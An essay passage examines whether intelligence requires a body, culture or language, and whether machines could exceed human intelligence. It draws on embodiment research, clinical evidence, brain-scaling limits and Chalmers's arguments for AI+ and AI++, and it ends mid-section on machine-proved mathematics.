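Every human brain used as an existence proof for general AI has belonged to someone with a body, a childhood and a culture. People learn to do algebra or plan a journey only after years of handling objects, feeling hunger and pain, picking up a language and being around others. Critics therefore object that intelligence belongs to a whole person in a society, and that a program that copied only what the brain does would leave out part of what makes people intelligent.

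### Why intelligence might need a body

Some critics argue that the body is part of thinking itself. As a potter shapes a bowl, for example, what her hands feel keeps changing what she decides to do, so she doesn't seem to finish a plan in her head before her hands carry it out. Others argue that a mind needs a body to develop, even if it could later do without one. A more modest claim is that a body is one useful source of training data, as when a child drops a glass and learns that glass breaks.

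If thinking required a living body, engineers could build artificial intelligence only by creating something alive. If the body didn't have to be alive, or if a mind needed one only while growing up, engineers would need robots or realistic simulated bodies. They might not have to raise many, because they could copy what one robot had learned into all the others. If a body only supplies data, developers without robots can get the same information elsewhere, though it may cost more.

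Critics of language models usually appeal to grounding, the connection between a word and what people have seen, felt or done. In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* reports that many experts consider grounding decisive for human thought and believe current language models lack it. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that these models' common sense is "skin deep" because their knowledge is limited to words.

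Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers sees no contradiction in this, and he argues that research on embodied thought supports only the weaker claim that some thinking involves the body. A pure thinker would still lack a good deal, such as a full grasp of what red looks like or the knowledge of how to ride a bicycle.

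The thought experiment concerns only what is possible. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think. He also allows that scientists might discover that all real thinking depends on a hidden process that requires senses. A machine without that process would then be doing something else, which he calls "schminking". But human-level AI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, so a machine that did so by schminking would still qualify.

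### Dreyfus, Brooks and everyday skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when programs worked by storing facts and applying rules to them. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) argues that the real difficulty was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, had suggested giving programs "frames", which list the facts that normally matter in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. It would need another frame to do that, then another to select that frame, and so on without end.

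Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem through skilled coping, their practised way of dealing with familiar surroundings. A teacher whose classroom gets too warm opens a window without first considering the chalk dust in the corners. Experience has changed how the teacher sees the room, so the window stands out when it matters. Following the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that this know-how is more basic than reasoning and doesn't rely on an internal description of the world.

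Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion by building machines. Earlier robots made an internal model of their surroundings and planned their movements from it, but the model went out of date whenever something moved. Brooks's insect-like robots kept checking their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, by the philosopher Müller (2007), argues that these robots had as much or as little internal representation as traditional AI, and differed from it because they lacked central control.

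In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, but only about 15 million to get from the predecessors of the great apes to humans in roughly their present form. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once perception and movement are in place. This assumes that the longer evolution took to solve a problem, the harder it is for engineers, which the history of flight gives reason to doubt. He was right that perception and movement are harder than they look, but engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, since machines learned to play chess and do mathematics without first learning to walk.

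Dreyfus welcomed Brooks's approach but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their environment and learned nothing, so they never faced the problem of deciding what was relevant. Brooks then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on the project, told Dreyfus that it had been making progress, but more slowly than expected. Brooks wondered whether researchers were missing something fundamental about living systems.

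Another reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepts that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments but denies that the environments have to be physical. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper and easier to repeat. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments.

Dreyfus concluded that even a good model of the brain would not be enough for a program to learn what matters to people. The program would also need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought this had no chance of happening in the real world. This is a claim about feasibility, and Selinger (2008) argues in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* that it is a mistake to read Dreyfus as ruling out every possible form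 of AI.

The conclusion is still too strong. To act sensibly among people, a machine has to predict what matters to them, but the same things don't have to matter to the machine. A vet can learn what frightens a horse without having a horse's body. Neural networks also learn what is relevant from examples instead of looking it up in a list, so Dreyfus's argument about frames doesn't apply to them directly. Chalmers suggests that training on large amounts of text may give a language model much of the background that Dreyfus thought only a body could provide.

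### Emotion and staying alive

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gave a different reason to think that intelligence needs a body. One of his patients, whom he called Elliot, still scored well on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. But he could spend hours on trivial choices, and he lost his savings in a bad business venture. Damasio proposed that bodily reactions, such as a racing heart or sweating palms, normally mark some options as good or bad before a person has thought them through.

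He and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two of the four decks had large prizes but even larger penalties. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for these decks and learned to avoid them. Patients with damage like Elliot's didn't sweat beforehand and kept choosing the bad decks.

Elliot's case is good evidence that reasoning isn't enough for sensible decisions and that something has to give the options a value, but much weaker evidence that a body has to do this. In 2001 the psychologists North and O'Carroll gave the card game to people with spinal cord injuries, whose brains receive less feedback from their bodies, and found no impairment. Damasio also thought that the brain can sometimes simulate a bodily reaction without producing it. If a brain can do that, a computer might too, and chess programs already give each position a value.

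Enactivists hold the more radical view that minds arise from the activity of living things. The philosopher Evan Thompson, a leading enactivist, argues that things matter to an organism only because it has to keep rebuilding itself to survive. For example, sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it. A computer doesn't have to rebuild itself to survive, so on this view nothing is good or bad for it.

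Even if Thompson is right, his view would limit what a machine cares about more clearly than what it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, whether or not it cares about running out of power. Enactivists could reply that goals set from outside will never produce the flexible judgement of an animal whose life is at stake. Engineers can test that prediction because it concerns behaviour, whereas the separate claim that intelligence requires metabolism concerns what a system is made of.

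### Evidence from people with unusual bodies

Some evidence from animals suggests that development depends on movement. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried a second kitten in a basket past the same scenery. The kittens that walked learned to guide their paws by sight. The passengers learned to do this only once they could move freely, and then caught up within days. The experiment didn't test whether movement matters for anything like reasoning.

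Human evidence bears more directly on intelligence. Some theories hold that people recognise an action by simulating it with the parts of the brain that control their own limbs. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) tested eight people born without normal arms, who could not have learned to simulate arm movements in this way. They watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. They needed a median of 4.3 steps in clip length to recognise an action, compared with 4.7 for people with typical arms.

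The researchers then showed an actor as just 12 moving dots. Seven of the participants recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, while people with typical arms recognised 14. The two groups did about equally well with leg actions. The eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse on both. Experience of using arms therefore seems to help when a scene is hard to make out, but people can understand arm movements without it.

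*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that people born with facial paralysis can be good at reading other people's facial expressions. The paper calls this an "existence proof" that vision alone can be enough, though it allows that most people may do it differently.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, warn against concluding too much from such cases. Someone born without arms has still seen other people use theirs, so they might simulate what an action looks like. Colour is a better test, because people can experience it only by sight. They describe research in which people blind from birth didn't seem to know the usual colours of animals, which suggests that sighted people's conversation is an unreliable source of this information. This supports the modest claim that the senses are a useful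 source of data.

Studying severely paralysed children can test whether a child has to move to become intelligent. Spinal muscular atrophy type 1 is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and without treatment a child with it never sits up unaided. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. The children had to choose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary with only the eyes or eyebrows. Their median IQ was 120, well above the average of 100, and IQ was almost uncorrelated with motor ability.

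The result has limitations. Zappa and colleagues had no control group, and they included only children who were in a stable condition and could signal yes and no. The first symptoms appeared at 4.4 months on average, so most of the children had moved a little as babies. Fifteen also used powered wheelchairs, which let them explore.

*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result, a median cognitive score of only 85 among 32 toddlers who had received modern drugs for the same disease. Children with better control of their hands tended to score higher, while general muscle function made no significant difference. Handling objects may help a child's mind to develop, as theories of embodied cognition predict. But the link could also arise because some test items require reaching or handling things, or because the disease harms both hand control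 and thinking. The toddlers scored much lower than the children in Zappa's study, even though treated children can usually move more than untreated ones. This suggests that movement is not the main cause of intelligence, but the comparison is uncertain because the two groups differed in age and took different tests.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months but later earned a university degree and wrote books. Chalmers notes that she kept touch, smell, taste and the sense of her own body, so she was far from a pure thinker. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who had never used her hands, yet was well read because other people had read to her. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited Madeleine in arguing against Dreyfus. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that others could move around in the world.

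He was right about the limits of this evidence. These people show that a human mind can develop without working hands, the ability to walk, clear speech, or sight and hearing after infancy. But they all had living bodies, felt hunger and pain, and inherited brains that had evolved in animals that moved. Only machines could test whether intelligence requires a living body, because no person can live without one.

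### Language and accumulated knowledge

Until her teacher arrived when she was six, Keller could communicate only with signs that she and her family had made up. Her progress after learning a language suggests that her education mattered more than her missing senses.

Deaf people in Nicaragua provide clearer evidence. Many grew up in hearing families that knew no sign language. After a school for deaf children opened in Managua in the late 1970s, the pupils began to create a new language, and each group of younger children made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether signers understood that a person with a false belief will act on it. Adults who had learned the early form of the language, which had few signs for thinking and knowing, mostly did badly, while younger signers did well. When some of the older group later learned more of these signs, their results improved.

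Other deaf Nicaraguans never learned any shared language. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four such adults, who held jobs and handled money. They could estimate quantities, but they couldn't reliably match a set of more than three objects with another set of exactly the same size. People without language can therefore still have a good deal of intelligence, but the lack of it can leave them without abilities as basic as exact counting.

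Culture also gives people knowledge that no individual could work out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian desert where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha. But despite their intelligence and desperation, they didn't prepare it using the method that earlier generations of Yandruwandha had developed, so their food probably still contained a substance that destroys vitamin B1.

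In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-olds with 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did about twice as well on problems that required learning from or understanding others. This suggests that much of the human advantage at that age is a talent for learning from other people, and that the advantage grows as children use this talent to learn their culture's knowledge.

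The evidence that a physical system can learn medicine or algebra is therefore a human brain among teachers, with a language and thousands of years of accumulated discoveries. A brain without a culture doesn't show this, since people with brains much like ours lived for most of the last 300,000 years without writing or algebra. But nobody gave the first humans a culture, so groups of human brains must also be able to create one, given enough time.

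The importance of culture is mostly good news for engineers. They need to build a machine that can learn from what people already know. It doesn't have to be able to rediscover all of human knowledge by itself, because no person can do that either.

### What text can replace

Text contains much of this knowledge, so training on it partly answers the cultural objection. A language model learns the results of human discovery without repeating the work. But training on text also confirms the objection, because the model depends on a culture that people with bodies created.

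The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but that an individual can learn the language without having such a body. If no one had ever had legs, there would probably be no word for "kick", yet a person who has never kicked anything can use the word correctly.

Collins tested on himself the related idea that someone can learn to talk like an expert through conversation alone. He had spent years talking with gravitational-wave physicists, but he had not done their work and could not have built a detector. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, most of the expert judges couldn't tell which was which. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, he concluded that a machine would need at most a minimal body to become intelligent, but admitted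 that nobody yet knew how to teach such a machine or how minimal its body could be.

Chalmers describes evidence that text can substitute for more sensory experience than one might expect. Language models trained only on text about colours arrange them in nearly the same pattern as models that have also processed images. In OpenAI's tests, versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images usually got equal or very similar scores on standard examinations. The version trained with images had a small advantage, which Chalmers thinks may have come from facts that were missing from the text.

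Text leaves out whatever people don't bother to write down or can't put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. A child also has teachers who notice and correct particular mistakes, which reading alone doesn't provide. Developers can supply some of what is missing by having people rate a model's answers, but the model may need video or a body to learn the rest.

### Building or simulating a body

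If intelligence requires a body, engineers can try to build one. Simulation makes this cheaper, because a virtual robot can fall over a million times without breaking. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while a separate program decided which turns to make. The hand could then manipulate a real cube, succeeding 60% of the time with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the time with the hardest ones. This shows that experience in a simulated body can transfer to a real one, but the training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, so the system learned far less efficiently than a child.

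A body and a world to explore have not been enough to produce human-like intelligence. In 2021 DeepMind trained simulated agents on hundreds of thousands of games in a virtual playground. The agents learned to handle games they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek, but did not learn language or mathematics. This doesn't refute the claim that intelligence has to develop in a body, since the playground was far simpler than a child's world and had no parents or teachers. Brunton and colleagues showed with their simulated fly that realistic movement isn't a sign of intelligence.

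Robots have gained a great deal from training on text and pictures. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from the web and training it further on records of robots' movements. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although no robot had practised that instruction. RT-2 was trained on the products of human culture first and on bodily movement second, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended.

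## From human level to beyond it

A machine with a suitable body, a long upbringing and access to everything people have written might still be no more capable than a person. No known brain exceeds the human level, so brains are not an existence proof for generally superhuman AI. People who expect such AI are extrapolating from brains to systems unlike any brain.

Extrapolation can be reliable when a known limit has a known cause. The tallest living tree is about 116 metres high, and biologists think trees can't grow much taller because they have to lift water to their highest leaves. Buildings don't have this limit, and the tallest is about seven times as high. Someone who understood what stops trees from growing could have predicted that taller structures were possible, but not how much taller. For intelligence too, it matters whether machines can avoid the causes of human limits, and how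 much further they could go if they did.

Chalmers defines AI+ as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Much of the evidence for AI+ gives little support to AI++.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a machine could exceed people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

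A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. If human-level AI is a computer program, its developers could create a speed superintelligence by running it on faster hardware. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than four days.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Developers could make one by copying a human-level AI thousands of times. Copying works best on tasks that divide into parts, such as checking a large program for errors, and helps much less when each step depends on the one before.

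A quality superintelligence can solve problems that people can't solve in practice, however much time or help they have. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A million chimpanzees, for example, would not invent algebra. Human-level AI doesn't lead directly to this kind of superiority, because faster hardware and more copies would not change the program's design. But a large, fast team of human-level AIs doing AI research might find a better one.

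If a human-level AI existed, running it faster than a human brain and making many copies of it would require few extra assumptions. The AI has to be digital, since nobody knows how to copy what a dish of living neurons has learned. There also has to be enough hardware. If the first human-level AI needed a whole data centre to think at human speed, nobody could immediately make thousands of copies or run it a hundred times faster.

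Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, but he thinks greater speed and more minds could have nearly the same effect. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he imagined a being that could achieve in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Fitting five years into one second is a speed-up of about 160 million, which faster thinking alone would not produce because much of the project's time went into building factories and separating uranium.

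### Limits that come from having an animal's brain

Many limits on human thought exist because the brain is part of an animal. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, compares the speeds of neurons and computers. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, a human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and runs on about 20 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives the power consumption of Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when the paper appeared.

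| Limit | Human brain | Electronic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Firing or switching rate | about 200 times a second at most | about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | 120 metres a second or less | 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Size | about 1.35 kilograms, inside a skull | a warehouse or larger |
| Power | about 20 watts | 21 million watts |

A brain does a remarkable amount with little power, and using more is not an advantage in itself. But the food an animal can find limits the power its brain can use, whereas engineers who need more power can build another power station.

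Slow signals also limit a brain's size. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back within a hundredth of a second. The system can then be at most 60 centimetres across if signals travel at 120 metres a second, or 1,500 kilometres across if they travel at the speed of light.

Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't be very wide in an animal that walks upright. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that the brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's energy use, so a larger brain would also need more food from the mother. By contrast, engineers can keep adding processors to a computer after switching it on.

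George suggested that brain research could help show which human limits come from hardware and which come from fundamental limits on algorithms. All the limits in the table come from hardware, and none applies to machines to anything like the same degree.

There is also reason to expect humans to be near the bottom of the range of intelligence that can support a civilisation, because culture changes much faster than genes. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation giving a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them. That is about 230,000 years for humans, who went from the first farms to computers in roughly 12,000 years. The first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation will therefore probably build computers before it evolves much further.

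The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who rejected Chalmers's case for AI++, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to produce a civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if the two were even close. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but we can't infer from it by how much.

### Why faster parts don't make a better thinker

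A transistor switches ten million times as fast as a neuron, but it does far less each time. A neuron can combine thousands of incoming signals, and billions of neurons do this at once. The brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps per second, so it has to do a great deal of work at each step.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the dangers of AI, tries to allow for this difference by supposing that reproducing the effect of one neuron's firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. Since transistors can switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

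This estimate covers how quickly one step can follow another, but not how much hardware the machine would need. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, running a simulated brain 10,000 times as fast as a real one would take about 10^21 operations per second, the combined capacity of more than 450 LineShine supercomputers. A more efficient design might need much less, but a machine's speed will depend on both how fast transistors switch and how much computing its owners can afford.

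Even a very fast machine might not be very intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which faster processing may not replace.

Walsh is right that speed doesn't supply missing abilities. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that the possibility of brain emulation weakens his comparison. A fast emulation of a person could already learn chess, so greater speed would let it learn and play more in the same time. It could also do years of reading quickly, although it would still have to wait for a plant to grow or a chemical to react.

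Speed and quality are also partly related. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes research on 29 healthy people in which those whose brain areas communicated fastest and most directly had the best working memory. Working memory is the ability to keep several things in mind at once, and people can usually manage only four or five. A machine that could hold thousands might notice relationships that a person would never see, but only if it could also use those items well.

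Another measure suggests that human thought is slow. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process only about 10 bits of relevant information per second in tasks as varied as typing and memorising. The figure includes only information that changes the outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

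*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection that this limit of 10 bits per second seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Most cognitive tasks depend mainly on deliberate thought, so machines have plenty of room to be faster at them. But speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, since a printer also produces far more than 10 bits per second.

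### Partial evidence from people and organisations

Differences between people suggest that modest changes to a brain can improve how well it thinks. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so size accounts for about 16% of the variation. Human brains are only about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees. But sperm whales have brains five times as large as ours, so size alone is not enough for human-level intelligence.

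A machine that matched the best physicist, the best novelist and the best negotiator in their own fields would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived. Each of these abilities has existed in some brain, but no brain has had them all. This is the closest that individual brains come to an existence proof for AI+. One reason nobody has all these abilities is that each takes years of practice, and a machine could practise much faster. The argument would fail if some of the abilities were incompatible, but there is little evidence that they are.

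The human level has not stayed fixed either. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and Hanson argued that this trend and cultural progress would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence without AI. Chalmers answered that at this rate scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for an equivalent of AI+ but not AI++. Even 90 points may be too high, because scores have stopped rising in some countries and people can get better at tests without improving as much at everything else.

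Organisations offer more direct evidence, because they already do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. But in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

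Much of an organisation's weakness comes from slow communication. People speak at about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages studied. On one estimate, an adult's memory holds about a billion bits, so telling someone all of it would take nearly ten months of non-stop talking. A computer connection can carry a billion bits in a second. Copies of a program could therefore share what each had learned, as long as they stored it in the same form. According to AI Impacts' excerpt, the first brain emulations could not share learning this way.

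Adding members to a group helps only with some tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

Organisations are thus an existence proof for ability beyond any individual's at tasks that people can divide up, but not for superhuman quality, because each part of the work still has to be simple enough for some member to do.

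### Why evolution has not already made us cleverer

If greater intelligence is possible and useful, it is reasonable to ask why people don't already have it. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) asked the same question about proposals to enhance people with drugs or genetic changes: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They gave three kinds of answer: conditions may have changed, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, or natural selection may not have favoured what we value.

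Changed conditions matter because larger brains have drawbacks. Signals have further to travel, for example. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons, can compensate by carrying them faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the energy.

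Brains save space and energy by having fewer long connections. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species whose brains vary 350-fold in size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, so signals took longer routes.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. A thin axon has so few channels in its membrane that one channel opening by chance can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that this makes axons extremely noisy once they narrow to 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

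Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, describes similar constraints from geometry, physics and energy, and considers whether they limit the brain's processing power. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit, and expects instead that each further improvement would be less worthwhile than the last.

Some of these drawbacks matter much less today. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the human cortex, with 16 billion neurons, uses about 249 kilocalories a day, and that one with 100 billion would use about 1,555. An extra 1,300 kilocalories a day could have been disastrous for a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but many people can now buy that much food for a few dollars. The larger cortex would run on about 75 watts, less than many incandescent light bulbs. Caesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous at birth.

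Engineers still face some of the constraints that limit brains, however. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, argues that vertebrates became more intelligent through changes in the brain's architecture and not simply through growth, partly because long-range wiring needs so many resources in a larger brain. He sees a parallel in AI hardware, where moving data also takes a great deal of energy. A bigger machine with the same design might therefore gain less capability than its size suggests.

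Evolution was also unable to use some materials and designs. Bostrom and colleagues think it probably couldn't have produced fast silicon chips, even if an animal would have benefited from them. They warn that this kind of explanation is incomplete if evolution could have achieved the same result by other means. The lack of silicon explains why no animal thinks thousands of times as fast as a person, but it doesn't explain why people aren't cleverer, because evolution could have given them more neurons. The drawbacks of larger brains better explain why it didn't.

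Finally, natural selection favoured surviving offspring rather than scientific discoveries. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, so there was no strong selection for skill at higher mathematics. Bostrom and Sandberg also note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. A machine designed for mathematics could therefore be much better at it than people without improving on anything that evolution optimised.

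Together, these answers explain why evolution's failure to go further is weak evidence of a limit. But Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that there is still good reason for caution, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers can't do with the best technology.

### Extending the method that produced AI

Room above the human level is of no use to engineers unless they can reach it. Chalmers's extension premise is that if people create AI, then AI+ will follow soon afterwards, absent defeaters. He argues for it like this:

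1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If so, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The claims about extending the method are therefore true by definition, and the argument depends on whether AI will come from an extendible method.

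Some ways of producing intelligence are not extendible. People already make human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Whole brain emulation may have a similar problem. Making a crude emulation more accurate could improve its thinking, but once it matches the original person, more accuracy only makes it a better copy. To get beyond that person's abilities, engineers would have to run the emulation faster, connect it to others or change its structure.

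Even so, an emulation would help researchers find better designs. They could add simulated neurons to one area, test the result and undo the change, which they can't do with a living brain. Chalmers therefore thinks a non-extendible method would probably lead to an extendible one.

He expects machine learning to be extendible, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This is plausible, but how far the system can improve depends on what it learns from. A system that only imitates people may have little left to gain once it matches them. Training a system to win games or find proofs that a computer can check avoids this limit, and machines already outperform experts in some domains.

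Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans are at a peak from which no easy path leads upwards, or that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no better. Either would require a coincidence, since nothing about chips or learning algorithms obviously depends on how intelligent their inventors are.

McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. If the best person scored 100 on some scale of intelligence, a method that could never get past 105 would still produce AI+. The extension premise is fairly plausible because it requires so little, but for the same reason it gives no support to AI++.

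### From somewhat to vastly above human

Chalmers's argument for AI++ relies on Good's idea that intelligent machines will design even more intelligent ones. It requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations there were.

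Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Walsh objects that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Even *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes Yampolskiy as expecting improvements to become smaller and less frequent once the easy ones have been made.

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference was small, and notes that people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing computers. These are good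 objections, and the example doesn't support the thesis as strongly as Chalmers needs it to.

Thorstad argues that good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell by a factor of 18.

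The chip industry also shows how progress can continue when ideas become harder to find, because it made up for lower research productivity by spending far more on research. Human-level AI could similarly increase research effort if its owners could run millions of copies as researchers. Progress would then speed up if research effort grew faster than the problems got harder, and slow down otherwise.

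Bottlenecks could still hold it back. Suppose a research project spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking and one-tenth on waiting for experiments. If machines do the thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

This stays below 10 however large s becomes. Faster thinkers could design quicker experiments or skip some, but they would have to keep removing bottlenecks.

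Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it depends on the scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument would fail on some scales of intelligence, so neither side can settle the matter until they agree on what to measure.

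Growth can also stop for reasons that nobody foresees. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth to predict an infinite world population by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder progress a short way beyond present knowledge. His objections therefore apply much more to AI++ than to AI+.

Machines might also become vastly superhuman by running faster and in greater numbers, without designing better successors. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that this would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, at least with present-day semiconductors. But the human brain runs human-level thought on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow that efficiency, even if engineers never match it. At that efficiency, the power used by the Frontier supercomputer would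 support about a million human-level minds.

George is right that evolution's success is no evidence for an arbitrarily powerful intelligence, but AI++ would not have to be unlimited. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI++ is impossible because a computer can't create a system that can compute things that computers can't. Chalmers answered that AI++ wouldn't need to compute such things. If ordinary computation is enough for both a mouse's intelligence and Einstein's, there is no obvious reason it wouldn't be enough for something far more intelligent than Einstein.

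Some problems would still be out of reach. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work of solving a puzzle, a machine a million times as fast as another could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. A more intelligent machine might find a shortcut that people had missed, but only if one exists.

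## What existing AI systems add as direct evidence

If a machine has done something, then it is possible for a machine to do it, and the same reasoning applies to brains. Once a computer has proved a theorem, we don't need an argument from neurons or evolution to show that computers can prove theorems. As with brains, one case shows only that something fitting the same description is possible, so the description has to include how the result was achieved. A proof that a machine found alone therefore supports a different conclusion from one it found with an expert's help, and a single success is no evidence that the machine is reliable.

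### New mathematics and physics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

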